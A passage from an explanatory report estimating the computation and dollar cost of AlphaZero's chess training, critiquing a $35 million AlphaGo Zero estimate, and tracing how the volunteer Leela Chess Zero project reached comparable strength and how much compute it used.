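The learner processed 2.87 billion positions in all. Learning from a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it. The learner first runs the network forwards, as in play. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much again. At 9 billion operations per position, the learner's total is

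2.87 billion × 9 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 0.3 petaflop/s-days. Self-play took about 375 times as much.

This ratio is more reliable than either total because a larger network would have increased the computing for self-play and learning in the same proportion. The ratio depends only on the 3.24 trillion evaluations in self-play and the 2.87 billion positions used for learning, each of which took as much computing as three evaluations. Even if self-play took only half as many evaluations, learning still accounted for only about half a per cent of the computing.

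The learner's total also helps show whether the *Science* paper's 16 second-generation TPUs were single chips or boards of four. Doing 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in nine hours requires about 800 trillion a second. Google rated each board at 180 trillion operations a second, or 45 trillion per chip. Sixteen chips would peak at 720 trillion, which is not enough, while sixteen boards would need only 28 per cent of their peak speed. The two papers therefore almost certainly describe the same hardware, with the preprint giving the number of chips and the *Science* paper giving the number of boards.

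### How far off could the estimate be?

The main uncertainty is how many of the 3.24 trillion simulations needed a new evaluation from the network. When a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, the rules determine the result, so the network isn't needed. A program can also store its evaluations and reuse one when it reaches the same position by a different order of moves. DeepMind did not publish how often either happened in training, but a quarter of all simulations would be a generous estimate for the two combined.

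AlphaZero may also have saved work by keeping part of its search tree. After a move, the part of the tree below that move is still valid, so the next search can start from it. AlphaGo Zero did this, and Silver and colleagues write in the preprint that AlphaZero's search was identical unless they specified otherwise. But AlphaZero's pseudocode starts a new tree for every move. The later study says that the program moved "upon reaching 800 MCTS [Monte Carlo tree search] simulations", which could mean 800 new simulations or 800 including those kept from the previous search.

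Keeping the tree probably reduced the total by much less than half, if at all. If half of the 800 evaluations for each move had been left over from the previous search, each move would have needed only 400 new ones, which a TPU could do in 20 milliseconds. To fill nine hours, the games would then have had to average 184 half-moves, or the chips must have been idle half the time or run at half the speed they reached in the match. All three are hard to believe.

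Rounding matters less. If the run lasted between 8.5 and 9.5 hours, the total changes by up to 6 per cent. The 40 milliseconds might be rounded up from 35. The average game would then have had about 105 half-moves, almost the same as in Braun's training games, and the total would be about 14 per cent higher.

| Assumption about self-play | Operations | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Every TPU at peak speed for nine hours | 1.5 × 10²² | 173 |
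| 35 milliseconds per move | 1.1 × 10²² | 129 |
| 20,000 evaluations a second per TPU (main estimate) | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 112 |
| 15,000 evaluations a second per TPU | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 84 |
| 15,000 simulations a second, a quarter of them without an evaluation | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 63 |

A reasonable range is 5 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²² operations, or about 60 to 170 petaflop/s-days. The upper end is firmer because it is the most that 5,000 first-generation TPUs could do in nine hours, so only an error in the number of chips or the length of the run could raise it much. The lower end depends on how much computation AlphaZero avoided and how long the chips stood idle, which only DeepMind's records could settle. The whole range is well within a factor of three of the main estimate, the margin Epoch AI allows for entries it labels "Confident".

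## What did the training cost, and what does the bill for one run leave out?

DeepMind has not published a cost for AlphaZero. Renting the chess run's 45,000 TPU-hours would have cost about $290,000 at the price Google charged for a newer chip in March 2018. Buying comparable hardware would have cost about $15 million, and the electricity probably cost a few hundred dollars. All three figures cover only one training run for chess, which was a small part of the project.

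### Renting the chips

Google began renting out TPUs on 12 February 2018, two months after the preprint, at $6.50 an hour. At that price, AlphaZero's self-play comes to

45,000 TPU-hours × $6.50 = $292,500,

or about two-thirds of a cent per training game. The first four hours, up to the point where AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, come to 20,000 × $6.50 = $130,000.

These figures are only a rough guide, because Google never rented out the first-generation TPUs that played the games. The price was for the second generation, as AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018) shows. Until then, Google had mostly kept its TPUs for its own services and research, including AlphaGo, according to TOP500, a website that tracks supercomputers. Supply was also limited at first, so an outside customer probably couldn't have rented 5,000 TPUs.

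According to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018), the $6.50 hourly price was for a board of four chips, not a single chip. Dividing it by four gives $1.63 per chip-hour and a total training cost of about $73,000.

However, a first-generation TPU had about half the peak speed of a whole second-generation board. If one board could replace two of the older chips, the self-play would have cost about $150,000. This is probably the fairest of the three conversions, although it treats integer and floating-point operations as equivalent.

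The cost also depends on the rental terms. In June 2018, Saeta announced a 70 per cent discount for customers who let Google interrupt their work (*Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*, 2018). Self-play is well suited to this arrangement because an actor that lost its TPU would lose only its current game, and an average game took 3.7 seconds. The discount would reduce the $292,500 to about $88,000.

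GPU prices provide a separate check. Google charged $1.46 an hour for a Tesla P100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with a peak of about 21 trillion operations a second (InfoQ, 2018). If P100s ran at 65 per cent of their peak, the utilisation estimated for AlphaZero's TPUs, 9.7 × 10²¹ operations would take about 197,000 GPU-hours and cost $288,000. The close match with $292,500 is a coincidence, but the result suggests that a few hundred thousand dollars is the right order of magnitude for early 2018.

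The learner used second-generation TPUs, the only hardware in the run with a real list price. At $6.50 an hour each, sixteen boards would cost $936 for nine hours.

### Buying the chips

Google has kept the cost of its TPUs private, and Jouppi and colleagues wrote that business reasons prevented them from publishing prices or data that might reveal them. The best substitute is the price of the Titan V, a graphics card that Silver and colleagues considered roughly as fast as a first-generation TPU at running a network. Nvidia launched it in December 2017 at $2,999, so 5,000 cards would have cost about $15 million, not including the servers to hold them.

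The 5,000 cards could be used for other work after the nine-hour chess run, so the run accounts for only a share of their purchase price. AI Impacts usually assumes a working life of three years, or about 26,000 hours, when it converts purchase prices into hourly ones. On that basis a Titan V costs 11 cents an hour, and the chess run's share of the purchase is about $5,100. If the cards stood idle half the time, that share would double.

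Even $10,000 is a small fraction of the rental price. Rent also has to cover servers, buildings, maintenance, unsold hours and profit, so the two figures should differ somewhat. The comparison suggests the run cost Google much less than an outside customer would have paid.

Fifty Titan Vs would have cost less, about $150,000, but would have needed roughly 38 days to play the same number of games.

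### Electricity

Jouppi and colleagues measured a TPU running a network called CNN0, which is probably the original AlphaGo's. At full load the TPU drew 118 watts, including its share of the server's power. At that rate, 5,000 TPUs would draw 590 kilowatts and use about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in nine hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses in a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the average price for American industrial customers in 2017, the electricity would have cost $370.

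The same paper also reports that a busy server with four TPUs drew 384 watts and that its design limit was 861 watts. The run would have used 4,300 kilowatt-hours at the first figure and 9,700 at the second. Even at the higher figure, with 50% more for cooling, the electricity bill would be only about $1,000.

One advantage of the energy estimate over the operation count is that it hardly depends on how hard the chips worked. At 10 per cent load, a TPU server running CNN0 used 88 per cent as much power as at full load. Jouppi and colleagues blamed the short design schedule, which left no time for many energy-saving features.

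| Way of pricing the self-play | First 4 hours | Full 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rental at $6.50 per TPU-hour | $130,000 | $292,500 |
| Rental, one second-generation board for two TPUs | $65,000 | $150,000 |
| Rental at $6.50 per TPU-hour, less 70 per cent | $39,000 | $88,000 |
| Rental, one second-generation board for four TPUs | $32,500 | $73,000 |
| Buying 5,000 Titan Vs | $15 million | $15 million |
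| Share of that purchase, over three years of constant use | $2,300 | $5,100 |
| Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $165 | $370 |

The rental figures are the most useful for someone outside Google who wanted to repeat the run in early 2018. DeepMind shared a parent company with the maker of the chips, so its cost for one more run was probably closer to the figures in the last two rows.

### The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero

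In a blog post titled *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, Dan Huang (2018) gave a much larger figure, estimating that it would cost around $35 million to replicate the experiments in the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaGo Zero was an earlier program that played Go, so the estimate doesn't cover chess.

DeepMind had not said how many machines AlphaGo Zero used for self-play, so Huang worked it out from the speed of play:

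1. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. At an average of 211 moves per game, this is about 1.03 billion moves.
2. Each move took 0.4 seconds, so one machine could play 648,000 moves in three days.
3. The run therefore needed about 1,595 machines. Huang took each machine to have four TPUs, for a total of 6,380.
4. At $6.50 per TPU-hour, 72 hours on those TPUs would cost $2,986,822.

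AlphaGo Zero also had a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, using a network with twice as many layers. Huang assumed that each move took twice as long and estimated that this run alone cost $35,354,222. Adding the three-day run brings the total to about $38 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but step 3 is doubtful. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play matches, but each training game may have used fewer. Its training searches ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. In AlphaZero's Go training, a single TPU ran 800 simulations in 0.2 seconds, which is the same speed, with a network of the same basic design. Each of AlphaGo Zero's training games therefore probably used one TPU too. If so, Huang's totals are four times too high, and the runs would have cost about $750,000 and $8.8 million. Like the $292,500 figure for AlphaZero, Huang's totals also use the price of a four-chip board for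 each chip.

Huang's estimate of $35 million is for AlphaGo Zero's longer Go run. Even if it is exactly right, it is about 120 times too high as a price for AlphaZero's chess training, because it corresponds to 5.4 million TPU-hours and the chess training used 45,000. The Go run lasted 40 days instead of nine hours, and a Go position takes several times as much arithmetic to evaluate as a chess position.

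Huang calls the estimate a ballpark figure for someone outside Google, and notes that the rental price probably included a healthy profit margin and that the total left out researchers' salaries.

### Settings inherited from earlier programs

Estimates of training cost normally cover only one run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), for example, estimates the cost of the final training run for 124 systems, and notes that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller. For AlphaZero, the cost of the final chess run excludes a good deal of earlier work.

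Some of that work went into choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a program doesn't learn for itself, such as how strongly its search favours unexplored moves. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to predict which settings are worth trying next. AlphaZero reused them, except for the exploration noise and the schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in each training step), according to Silver and colleagues in the *Science* paper. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that AlphaZero used the same set, which is right apart from those two exceptions and a few settings on its list that no longer applied, such as the win margin for accepting a new network.

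DeepMind did not publish how much computing it used to tune AlphaGo Zero, but figures exist for the original AlphaGo. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to tune one setting at a time. For each value of a setting, AlphaGo played 1,000 games of about 20 minutes each, which took 400 GPUs about 6.7 hours. Trying five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days, or about 80,000 GPU-hours. That is more chip-hours than AlphaZero's whole chess run, although the GPUs were probably slower than AlphaZero's chips.

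DeepMind switched to Bayesian optimisation, with only 50 games per trial, to reduce the computing needed. At the same pace of play, a trial would take about 134 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues expected to find good settings within a few hundred trials, and 300 trials would take about 40,000 GPU-hours. DeepMind repeated the process many times while developing AlphaGo.

In two rounds before the 2016 match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50 per cent to 63.2 per cent in one round and 64.4 per cent in the other, a gain of about 100 Elo points each time. The team passed the settings on to the developers of the next version.

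Tuning also influenced the design. AlphaGo originally judged positions partly by roll-outs, quickly playing a game to the end with simple moves. As its value network improved, the optimiser gave roll-outs less and less weight, which eventually led the team to drop them in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero didn't use them either, so its chess run benefited from earlier Go experiments.

How much of the tuning cost to count toward AlphaZero is a matter of judgement. DeepMind would have needed the tuning for Go anyway, and reusing it for chess cost nothing extra. But a team without it would have had to find workable settings itself, and $290,000 would be too low a budget.

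### Repeated runs, other experiments and matches

DeepMind repeated the chess run to check the result, which used more computing. The main text of the *Science* paper doesn't give the number of runs, but the phrase "all independent runs" suggests at least three. If there were three full runs, the two extra ones would add $585,000 at $6.50 per TPU-hour.

Silver and colleagues also experimented with the design. In the preprint, they mention encoding chess and shogi moves as one flat list instead of a stack of planes, which gave almost the same final result but made training slightly slower. They add that training worked well with many reasonable representations of the board, which implies that they tried several. Neither paper gives the computing used for these tests or reports any experiments that failed outright.

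Failures are normal in such projects. Braun, who trained a chess program for 2.5 days on eight GPUs, reports a series of plausible improvements that did not help and three failures that needed investigation. The 480 GPU-hours of the final run do not include that work.

The matches used a lot of hardware time. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish, each game allowed 3 hours plus 15 seconds per move. If each player had that much time and used all of it, a game of 70 full moves would last about 6.6 hours, and 1,000 such games would occupy AlphaZero's four TPUs for about 26,000 TPU-hours, more than half as many as the training used. Most games probably ended sooner, and the TPUs would have been idle during Stockfish's moves. But AlphaZero also played many other matches. The preprint reports 100 games from each of 12 popular openings, and the *Science* paper adds matches against a newer Stockfish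 and against a version with an opening book.

Salaries may well have been the largest expense. Both papers have the same 13 authors. Assuming, for illustration, that each cost $200,000 a year, employing all 13 for six weeks would cost more than renting the TPUs for the chess run.

### The shogi and Go runs

DeepMind's main claim for AlphaZero was that one method could master three games, and it trained a separate network for each game. Each run used 5,000 TPUs for self-play. The table is based on a price of $6.50 per TPU-hour and power use of 118 watts per TPU.

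| | Chess | Shogi | Go, preprint | Go, *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million | 140 million |
| Self-play TPU-hours | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Rental | $290,000 | $390,000 | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| Electricity (megawatt-hours) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 20 | 184 |

According to the *Science* figures, the three runs took 1,665,000 TPU-hours, which would have cost $10.8 million to rent. Chess's share of the total was 2.7 per cent by those figures and 16 per cent by the preprint's.

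DeepMind did not explain why the Go figures changed. The rest of the data suggests that it trained the Go network again, so the typo that Yamashita suspected is unlikely. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 steps, a pace that would finish 700,000 steps in 34 hours. In the *Science* paper, it did so after 30 hours and 74,000 steps, which is close to the pace for a 13-day run. A typo in the total would not have changed this milestone to match. The learning rate also changed, starting at 0.2 for every game in the preprint but at 0.02 for Go in the settings that Lai posted later.

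The later run played 200 games for each training step, up from 30. It passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps, but used 150,000 TPU-hours to do so, up from 40,000. The benefit is hard to see in the match results. Against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero won 60 games out of 100 in the preprint and 61 per cent in the *Science* paper, although the two matches had different time limits.

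If DeepMind did train the Go network twice, the project's total computing also includes the first run, which used 170,000 TPU-hours, nearly four times as many as the chess run.

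## What did Leela Chess Zero need to reach AlphaZero's strength?

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero trained on volunteers' computers, probably matched the original's strength in the first half of 2019, after about a year of self-play. The training run that reached this strength took perhaps three times as much computation as AlphaZero's chess run, and all of Leela's runs up to then combined took about ten times as much. These figures are rough, partly because DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could play against it.

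### How the volunteers trained it

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero on the TalkChess forum on 9 January 2018. That April, Albert Silver (a chess writer, not the David Silver of the AlphaZero papers) interviewed him for ChessBase in *Leela Chess Zero* (2018). Linscott had already tried a small version with a co-worker, but they could not generate nearly enough games. Then Leela Zero, a Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, began to attract volunteers who donated computing time, and Linscott adapted it for chess.

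Leela Chess Zero's division of labour is similar to that between AlphaZero's actors and learner. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, each volunteer runs a client program that downloads the latest network from a central server, plays games against itself and uploads them. Once enough games have arrived, a central machine trains the next network and the server distributes it. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) explains that self-play takes most of the computing, so the project asked volunteers to do that part.

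DeepMind had 5,000 identical chips running non-stop, whereas Leela had whatever graphics cards people owned, for as long as they left them on.

### Small networks, February to June 2018

Leela Chess Zero's self-play began at the end of February. On 20 March, the TalkChess thread *LCZero update* discussed the twelfth network, which still gave pieces away. The network was rated about 3100 on the project's own scale, where random play is zero. One contributor to the thread estimated its real strength at about 1050, the level of a beginner.

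A month later it was playing like a strong human. In *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess just before a match on 22 April, Lystad gave its estimated rating as 2500 after more than 4.6 million games. In the interview, published on 26 April, Linscott gave 8.2 million games and a rating between 2600 and 2800, compared with about 3300 for Stockfish. The two game counts can't both have been current, because together they would imply at least half a million games a day, about three times the rate the developers reported in May.

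Linscott compared Leela's 8.2 million games with AlphaZero's 44 million. Leela had played almost a fifth as many games, but had done a much smaller share of the computation because its network was smaller. It then had 10 residual blocks with 128 filters per layer, while AlphaZero's had about 20 blocks with 256. Halving both numbers cuts the work per evaluation to about an eighth, or 0.4 billion operations. At 135 half-moves per game and 800 simulations per half-move, 8.2 million games come to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 4 per cent of AlphaZero's total.

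In May the ratings became erratic. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) lists several faults the developers found. One was that the program that played the games ignored the counter for the fifty-move rule (a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move), although the network had learned to use it. Fixing this raised the rating, but it soon fell again.

The developers eventually blamed overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely and copes worse with new ones. Volunteers were playing about 160,000 games a day, with about 135 positions in each:

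160,000 × 135 = 21.6 million new positions a day.

The central machine was producing about six networks a day, each from 50,000 steps of 1,024 positions:

6 × 50,000 × 1,024 ≈ 307 million positions used a day.

Leela Chess Zero trained on each position about 14 times, while AlphaZero trained on each less than once on average. When the developers reduced the influence of game results on training, Leela's rating immediately started rising, which supports their diagnosis.

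Folkert Huizinga, who ran the training, proposed copying DeepMind's published settings as closely as possible, since nobody on the team had enough computing power to find better ones. Huizinga also wanted everyone to switch quickly to lc0, a much faster rewrite of the engine.

### The numbered runs, June 2018 to May 2019

Test10, the first large run, started in June with a network of 20 blocks and 256 filters, close in size to AlphaZero's. It used the project's training games from about the 15 millionth to the 67 millionth. Those 52 million games took about two months, at roughly 800,000 a day. That was five times the rate in May, and each network evaluation took more than twice as much computation as it had then.

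*How to follow test20 experiment* (ovi..., 2018), written by a contributor with no background in AI, reports that test10 had a rating of about 3100 after 12 million games and finished at 3488. Most of the improvement thus came in the first quarter of the games. Leela also improved in tournaments. When it entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in April, it lost nearly every game in the lowest division, but it won that division in August.

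The developers ended test10 on 30 August and started again from random play, hoping to reach a higher maximum strength. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) lists the changes for the new run, test20. The developers corrected another fault with the fifty-move counter, which had been in the wrong place in test10's training data, and planned to produce about 40 networks a day, compared with about four at the start of test10. At first, volunteers' clients were idle for more than a day while the developers worked out why the first network wasn't learning.

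They expected test20 to overtake test10 in six or seven weeks. It never did, and they suspended it on 16 November.

After 12 million games, test20's rating was about 2500, some 600 points below test10's at the same stage. The main suspected cause was c_puct, a constant that controls how readily the search tries moves it has neglected. Test10 used about 1.2. DeepMind had not published AlphaZero's value, and for test20 the developers chose 5, the value DeepMind had given for the original AlphaGo. Test30, which ran alongside test20 from September, also used 5, along with a technique meant to counteract the side effects.

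Then, on 6 December, DeepMind published the *Science* paper and its pseudocode. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) describes "frantic activity" among the developers. They read AlphaZero's c_puct as 2.4, about twice test10's value and half of test20's. They also learned that AlphaZero stopped choosing moves partly by chance after each player's fifteenth move. Leela had kept choosing moves partly by chance for the whole game, which trained it to evaluate endgames as if blunders were likely. In the TalkChess thread *Alphazero news*, Pascutto wrote that this difference would explain much of Leela's endgame trouble.

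By then Leela's best network for tournaments was still one from test10, and the project had made no progress in playing strength for almost six months. Morale suffered and some volunteers left. The developers stopped experimenting, cut test30's learning rate on 19 December and soon had a stronger network, after which the number of contributors began to recover. (The blog doesn't say how many there were.)

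Leela reached the TCEC final in February 2019 with Test30 and lost to Stockfish, 49.5 to 50.5. Test40 began in mid-February, and a network derived from it won the next final in May, 53.5 to 46.5.

| Run | Dates | Network (blocks × filters) | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early networks | February to June 2018 | up to 15 × 192 | about 15 million |
| Test10 | June to August 2018 | 20 × 256 | about 52 million |
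| Test20 | August to November 2018 | probably 20 × 256 | about 59 million by late October |
| Test30 | from September 2018 | probably 20 × 256 | about 70 million by late December |
| Test40 | from February 2019 | probably 20 × 256 | about 80 million by early May |

The last three game counts are estimates. Test20 used 32,000 games for each new network and had produced about 1,840 networks by late October, which gives 59 million games, or about a million a day. The test30 estimate assumes the same number of games per network, and the test40 estimate assumes the same number per day. The network size is inferred from the Chessprogramming wiki, which lists no larger network for the period.

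### When did Leela match AlphaZero?

A match between Leela and AlphaZero would have been the simplest test of whether Leela had reached AlphaZero's strength, but DeepMind did not release the program or its trained networks. Lai, of DeepMind, said releasing them would have little scientific value. DeepMind published games from its main match with Stockfish and from the games with set openings, but not those in which Stockfish used an opening book.

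Leela's training ratings were not a reliable measure of its strength, because they came from matches between successive networks, and a network can learn to beat its predecessor without getting much better against anyone else. In TalkChess' *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, Kai Laskos reported that one early test10 network was rated 140 points above another in self-play but 30 points below it in Laskos's own tests. Test30's self-play rating eventually passed 11,000, although a realistic figure was 3400 to 3500, according to Leela Chess Zero's blog. DeepMind avoided the worst of this problem by including Stockfish in the games it used to rate AlphaZero.

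In June 2018, a user in the same TalkChess thread checked the ten example games from AlphaZero's preprint for blunders. The user found none by AlphaZero but thought Leela would have made moderate mistakes in three or four of the games. This is reasonable evidence that Leela was still weaker at that point. However, the games would be a poor test of whether the two programs were equally strong, because DeepMind had picked ten of AlphaZero's wins, and a program's best games make it look more accurate than it is.

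AlphaZero and Leela can therefore be compared only through their results against Stockfish. In the 1,000-game match in the *Science* paper, AlphaZero scored 57.5 per cent against Stockfish 8, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Leela's results in the two TCEC finals correspond to a deficit of about 3 points in February 2019 and a lead of about 24 in May. However, Leela faced a newer and stronger Stockfish, as version 10 was already out by December 2018.

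If the playing conditions were equivalent, test30 matched AlphaZero if Stockfish had gained about 55 points since version 8, and test40 did if Stockfish had gained about 28. Two major releases could easily have added that much, so the results suggest that Leela had matched AlphaZero by May 2019 and may have done so by February.

These results fall well short of proof. A hundred games between such evenly matched engines leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 30 Elo points, so even Leela's victory in May could have been luck. Leela also ran on different hardware. At a TCEC event in 2018, it searched about 22,000 positions a second from the starting position, just over a quarter of the speed reported in AlphaZero's preprint. A slower machine would have held Leela back, which makes its results more impressive by an unknown amount.

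Leela had hardware much closer to AlphaZero's in the autumn 2018 Chess.com championship. It ran on four Tesla V100s, which are data-centre cards built on the same chip as the Titan V. Using a test10 network, it finished third. Stockfish won, again in a newer version than the one AlphaZero had beaten. The result is mild evidence that test10 was not yet as strong as AlphaZero, and the project's later progress also suggests this.

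Comparing two engines by their results against a third may be unreliable. One contributor to *Alphazero news* questioned whether a gain of 50 or 100 points against one kind of opponent means the same gain against another, and saw no agreed definition of fair hardware for programs built so differently. A program could also be unusually good at exploiting Stockfish's weaknesses.

Repeating the *Science* match with Leela in AlphaZero's place would remove some of these doubts, but the 1,000 games, at up to 6.6 hours each, could take one pair of machines nine months.

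*What is Lc0?*, the developers' introduction on the Leela Chess Zero wiki, says that the project's networks have surpassed AlphaZero, but the sentence gives no date and mentions no test. *On the Road to Perfection?*, a study of Leela's endgame play by Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), says the same and puts the date at 2020. The only source it cites for this is the wiki page, so it is not independent confirmation.

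The winner of the May 2019 final also had an advantage that AlphaZero lacked. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) explains that the developers had further trained a test40 network on games whose results they had corrected with tablebases, databases of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. The ordinary test40 networks had since improved, and in June the developers weren't sure whether the further-trained network was still stronger. The extra training therefore probably moved the date of parity by weeks at most.

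May 2019 is the most defensible date on this evidence, with February 2019 possible and 2020 the cautious choice.

Leela's strength today is little evidence about AlphaZero's method, because the project has changed so much of that method. In 2022 Leela switched to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Many of its tournament networks learn from games that other Leela networks played, and one large run in 2022 started from a network trained on an earlier run's data. By June 2025, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games, over 50 times as many as AlphaZero.

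### Leela's training in AlphaZero's units

The method used for AlphaZero's self-play also works for Leela's. With 20 blocks of 256 filters, an evaluation takes about 3.1 billion operations, slightly more than for AlphaZero's 19 blocks. Leela also ran about 800 simulations per half-move. For test10, the total is

52 million games × 135 half-moves × 800 simulations × 3.1 billion operations ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations.

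By early May 2019, all the runs together had used about 320 million games: 67 million up to the end of test10, 170 million in the five and a half months before test40, and 80 million in test40 itself.

| | AlphaZero | Test10 | Test40, to May 2019 | All Leela runs, to May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 44 million | 52 million | about 80 million | about 320 million |
| Half-moves per game | 92 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
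| Operations | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Petaflop/s-days | 112 | 200 | 310 | 1,200 |
| Hours on one TPU or Titan V | 45,000 | 78,000 | 120,000 | 450,000 |
| Compared with AlphaZero | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10 |

The last column leaves out the first 15 million games, whose small networks would add no more than about 2 per cent.

Game length is the least reliable of these inputs. The figure of 135 half-moves dates from May 2018, and later runs may have had shorter games because the developers adjusted the rules for resigning. If the games were as short as AlphaZero's, test40 would have used 1.9 times as much computation as AlphaZero instead of 2.8 times, and all the runs together would have used about 7 times as much.

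Another reason the total is probably a little too high is that most contributions around the new year went to test35, an experiment with a 10-block network that needed far less arithmetic. Like the main estimate for AlphaZero, these figures also count every simulation as a new evaluation, although Leela reuses some stored evaluations.

If test30 had already reached AlphaZero's strength, the run would have been about the same size as test40, but the cumulative total would fall to six or seven times AlphaZero's. Either way, Leela needed more computation than AlphaZero, though not thousands of times more.

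### Why it took months instead of hours

AlphaZero's run lasted nine hours. Leela took about 430 days from its first self-play games to early May 2019, roughly 1,150 times as long. Part of the difference is that Leela used ten times as much computation. The remaining factor of about 115 comes from Leela having less computing power at any one time.

Five hundred Titan Vs running continuously could have done AlphaZero's 45,000 chip-hours in under four days, but the volunteers never had close to that much computing power. Test10's 78,000 hours, spread over about two months, equal the work of about 50 Titan Vs running continuously. That autumn the project played a million games a day, which would take about 60. In May 2018, with slower software and a smaller network, the whole project was doing the work of about four Titan Vs.

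Far more than 60 people may have been contributing. If a Titan V was as fast as about five GTX 1080s, the ratio Rémi Coulom had assumed for a TPU, 60 Titan Vs would equal 300 GTX 1080s running day and night, or 900 running eight hours a day. The available records don't show how much of the shortfall came from slow cards and how much from cards that were switched off.

It is also unclear why output rose more than tenfold between May and the summer. The switch to lc0 must have helped, and test10 coincided with growing interest in the project, but the two effects are hard to separate.

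The calendar gives a better idea of where the time went:

| Period | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late February to late June 2018 | 4 months | Small networks, slow software and early bugs |
| Late June to end of August 2018 | 2 months | Test10 |
| September 2018 to mid-February 2019 | 5½ months | Test20, test30 and the search for better settings |
| Mid-February to early May 2019 | 2½ months | Test40 |

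With the computing power it had in autumn 2018 and good settings from the start, Leela could have played test40's games in under three months. The other 11 or so months went to building up the project and learning how to train the network. Copying AlphaZero's run exactly would have taken about a month with the same computing power.

DeepMind's omissions account for a good part of those 11 months, but not all. Test20 and test30 ran for more than three months with a c_puct about twice AlphaZero's. Linscott also told Albert Silver that chess had required a change to the network's policy head that the preprint omitted. In December 2018, Lai said that others could now easily replicate AlphaZero from the pseudocode, which was much truer than it would have been a year earlier.

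But Leela's developers caused some of the delay themselves. The preprint gave enough information to work out that AlphaZero seldom reused a position, yet they trained on each position 14 times. The problems with the fifty-move counter were ordinary programming errors. Test40 doesn't isolate the effect of the missing details either, because by then the developers had also added improvements that AlphaZero never had.

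Slow runs meant that mistakes took longer to discover. The contributor who followed test20 estimated that each experiment took about two months, long enough for DeepMind to repeat its nine-hour chess run about 160 times. DeepMind could have found out within a day whether a setting worked, but Leela's volunteers did not learn until autumn that test20's c_puct was wrong.

### Who paid

Volunteers paid for their own graphics cards and electricity, and someone donated the machine that trained the networks, so there was no single bill for the whole project. When the main training server broke down in 2019, the project moved to temporary machines in the cloud.

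Some of the volunteers' computing also came from Google, DeepMind's sister company. A post on Lichess invited people to help "for free" by running Leela Chess Zero's client on Google Colab, which lends out graphics cards for machine-learning research, or on Google Cloud. The project's wiki had guides to doing so with free Google credits.

At the early-2018 rental price of a Tesla P100, renting equivalent hardware would have cost about $800,000 for Leela's test40 run and about $3 million for all its runs up to May 2019. AlphaZero's self-play would have cost $288,000 at the same price.

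The volunteers actually spent much less, since most of them presumably already owned their cards. If they had all used GTX 1080s, which draw about 180 watts each, the runs would have taken about 2.3 million card-hours and 410,000 kilowatt-hours. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households paid, the electricity would have cost about $53,000 for the cards alone. AlphaZero's nine hours of self-play used perhaps $370 worth of electricity. Leela's electricity cost over a hundred times as much for ten times the computation, because home graphics cards used several times as much energy as TPUs for the same work and households paid nearly twice as much per kilowatt-hour.

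## How much less compute did later self-play programs need?

KataGo, a 2019 Go program, surpassed a close copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computing. AlphaZero's early training method therefore probably used far more computing than Go required. The evidence for chess is weaker. A 2026 chess program trained with roughly a hundredth of AlphaZero's arithmetic operations, but nobody has shown that it plays as well.

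Comparisons like these are fair only if both programs play the same game, reach the same strength and use the same amount of search when tested. A Go position takes several times as much arithmetic to evaluate as a chess position, a slightly weaker program may need much less compute to train, and a longer search can make up for less training. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

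### ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo was Facebook's copy of AlphaZero for Go. Tian and colleagues trained it to a superhuman level in nine days, but their full run used 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, or 768,000 GPU-hours, and produced 20 million games. At about 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, that is roughly 6 trillion simulations, with a network about the size of AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's two published Go runs used about 2.4 trillion and 22 trillion simulations. ELF OpenGo's total falls between them, so it provides no evidence that the later program needed less compute.

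It also never played AlphaZero, and its best-known test of strength is hard to interpret. A prototype won 20–0 against professionals, including the players then ranked third and fifth in the world, but it can't be reproduced because its developers changed the code during training. The network from the main run matched the prototype's strength after about 1 million of its 1.5 million training steps. If training ran at an even pace, it reached that point closer to day 11 than day nine.

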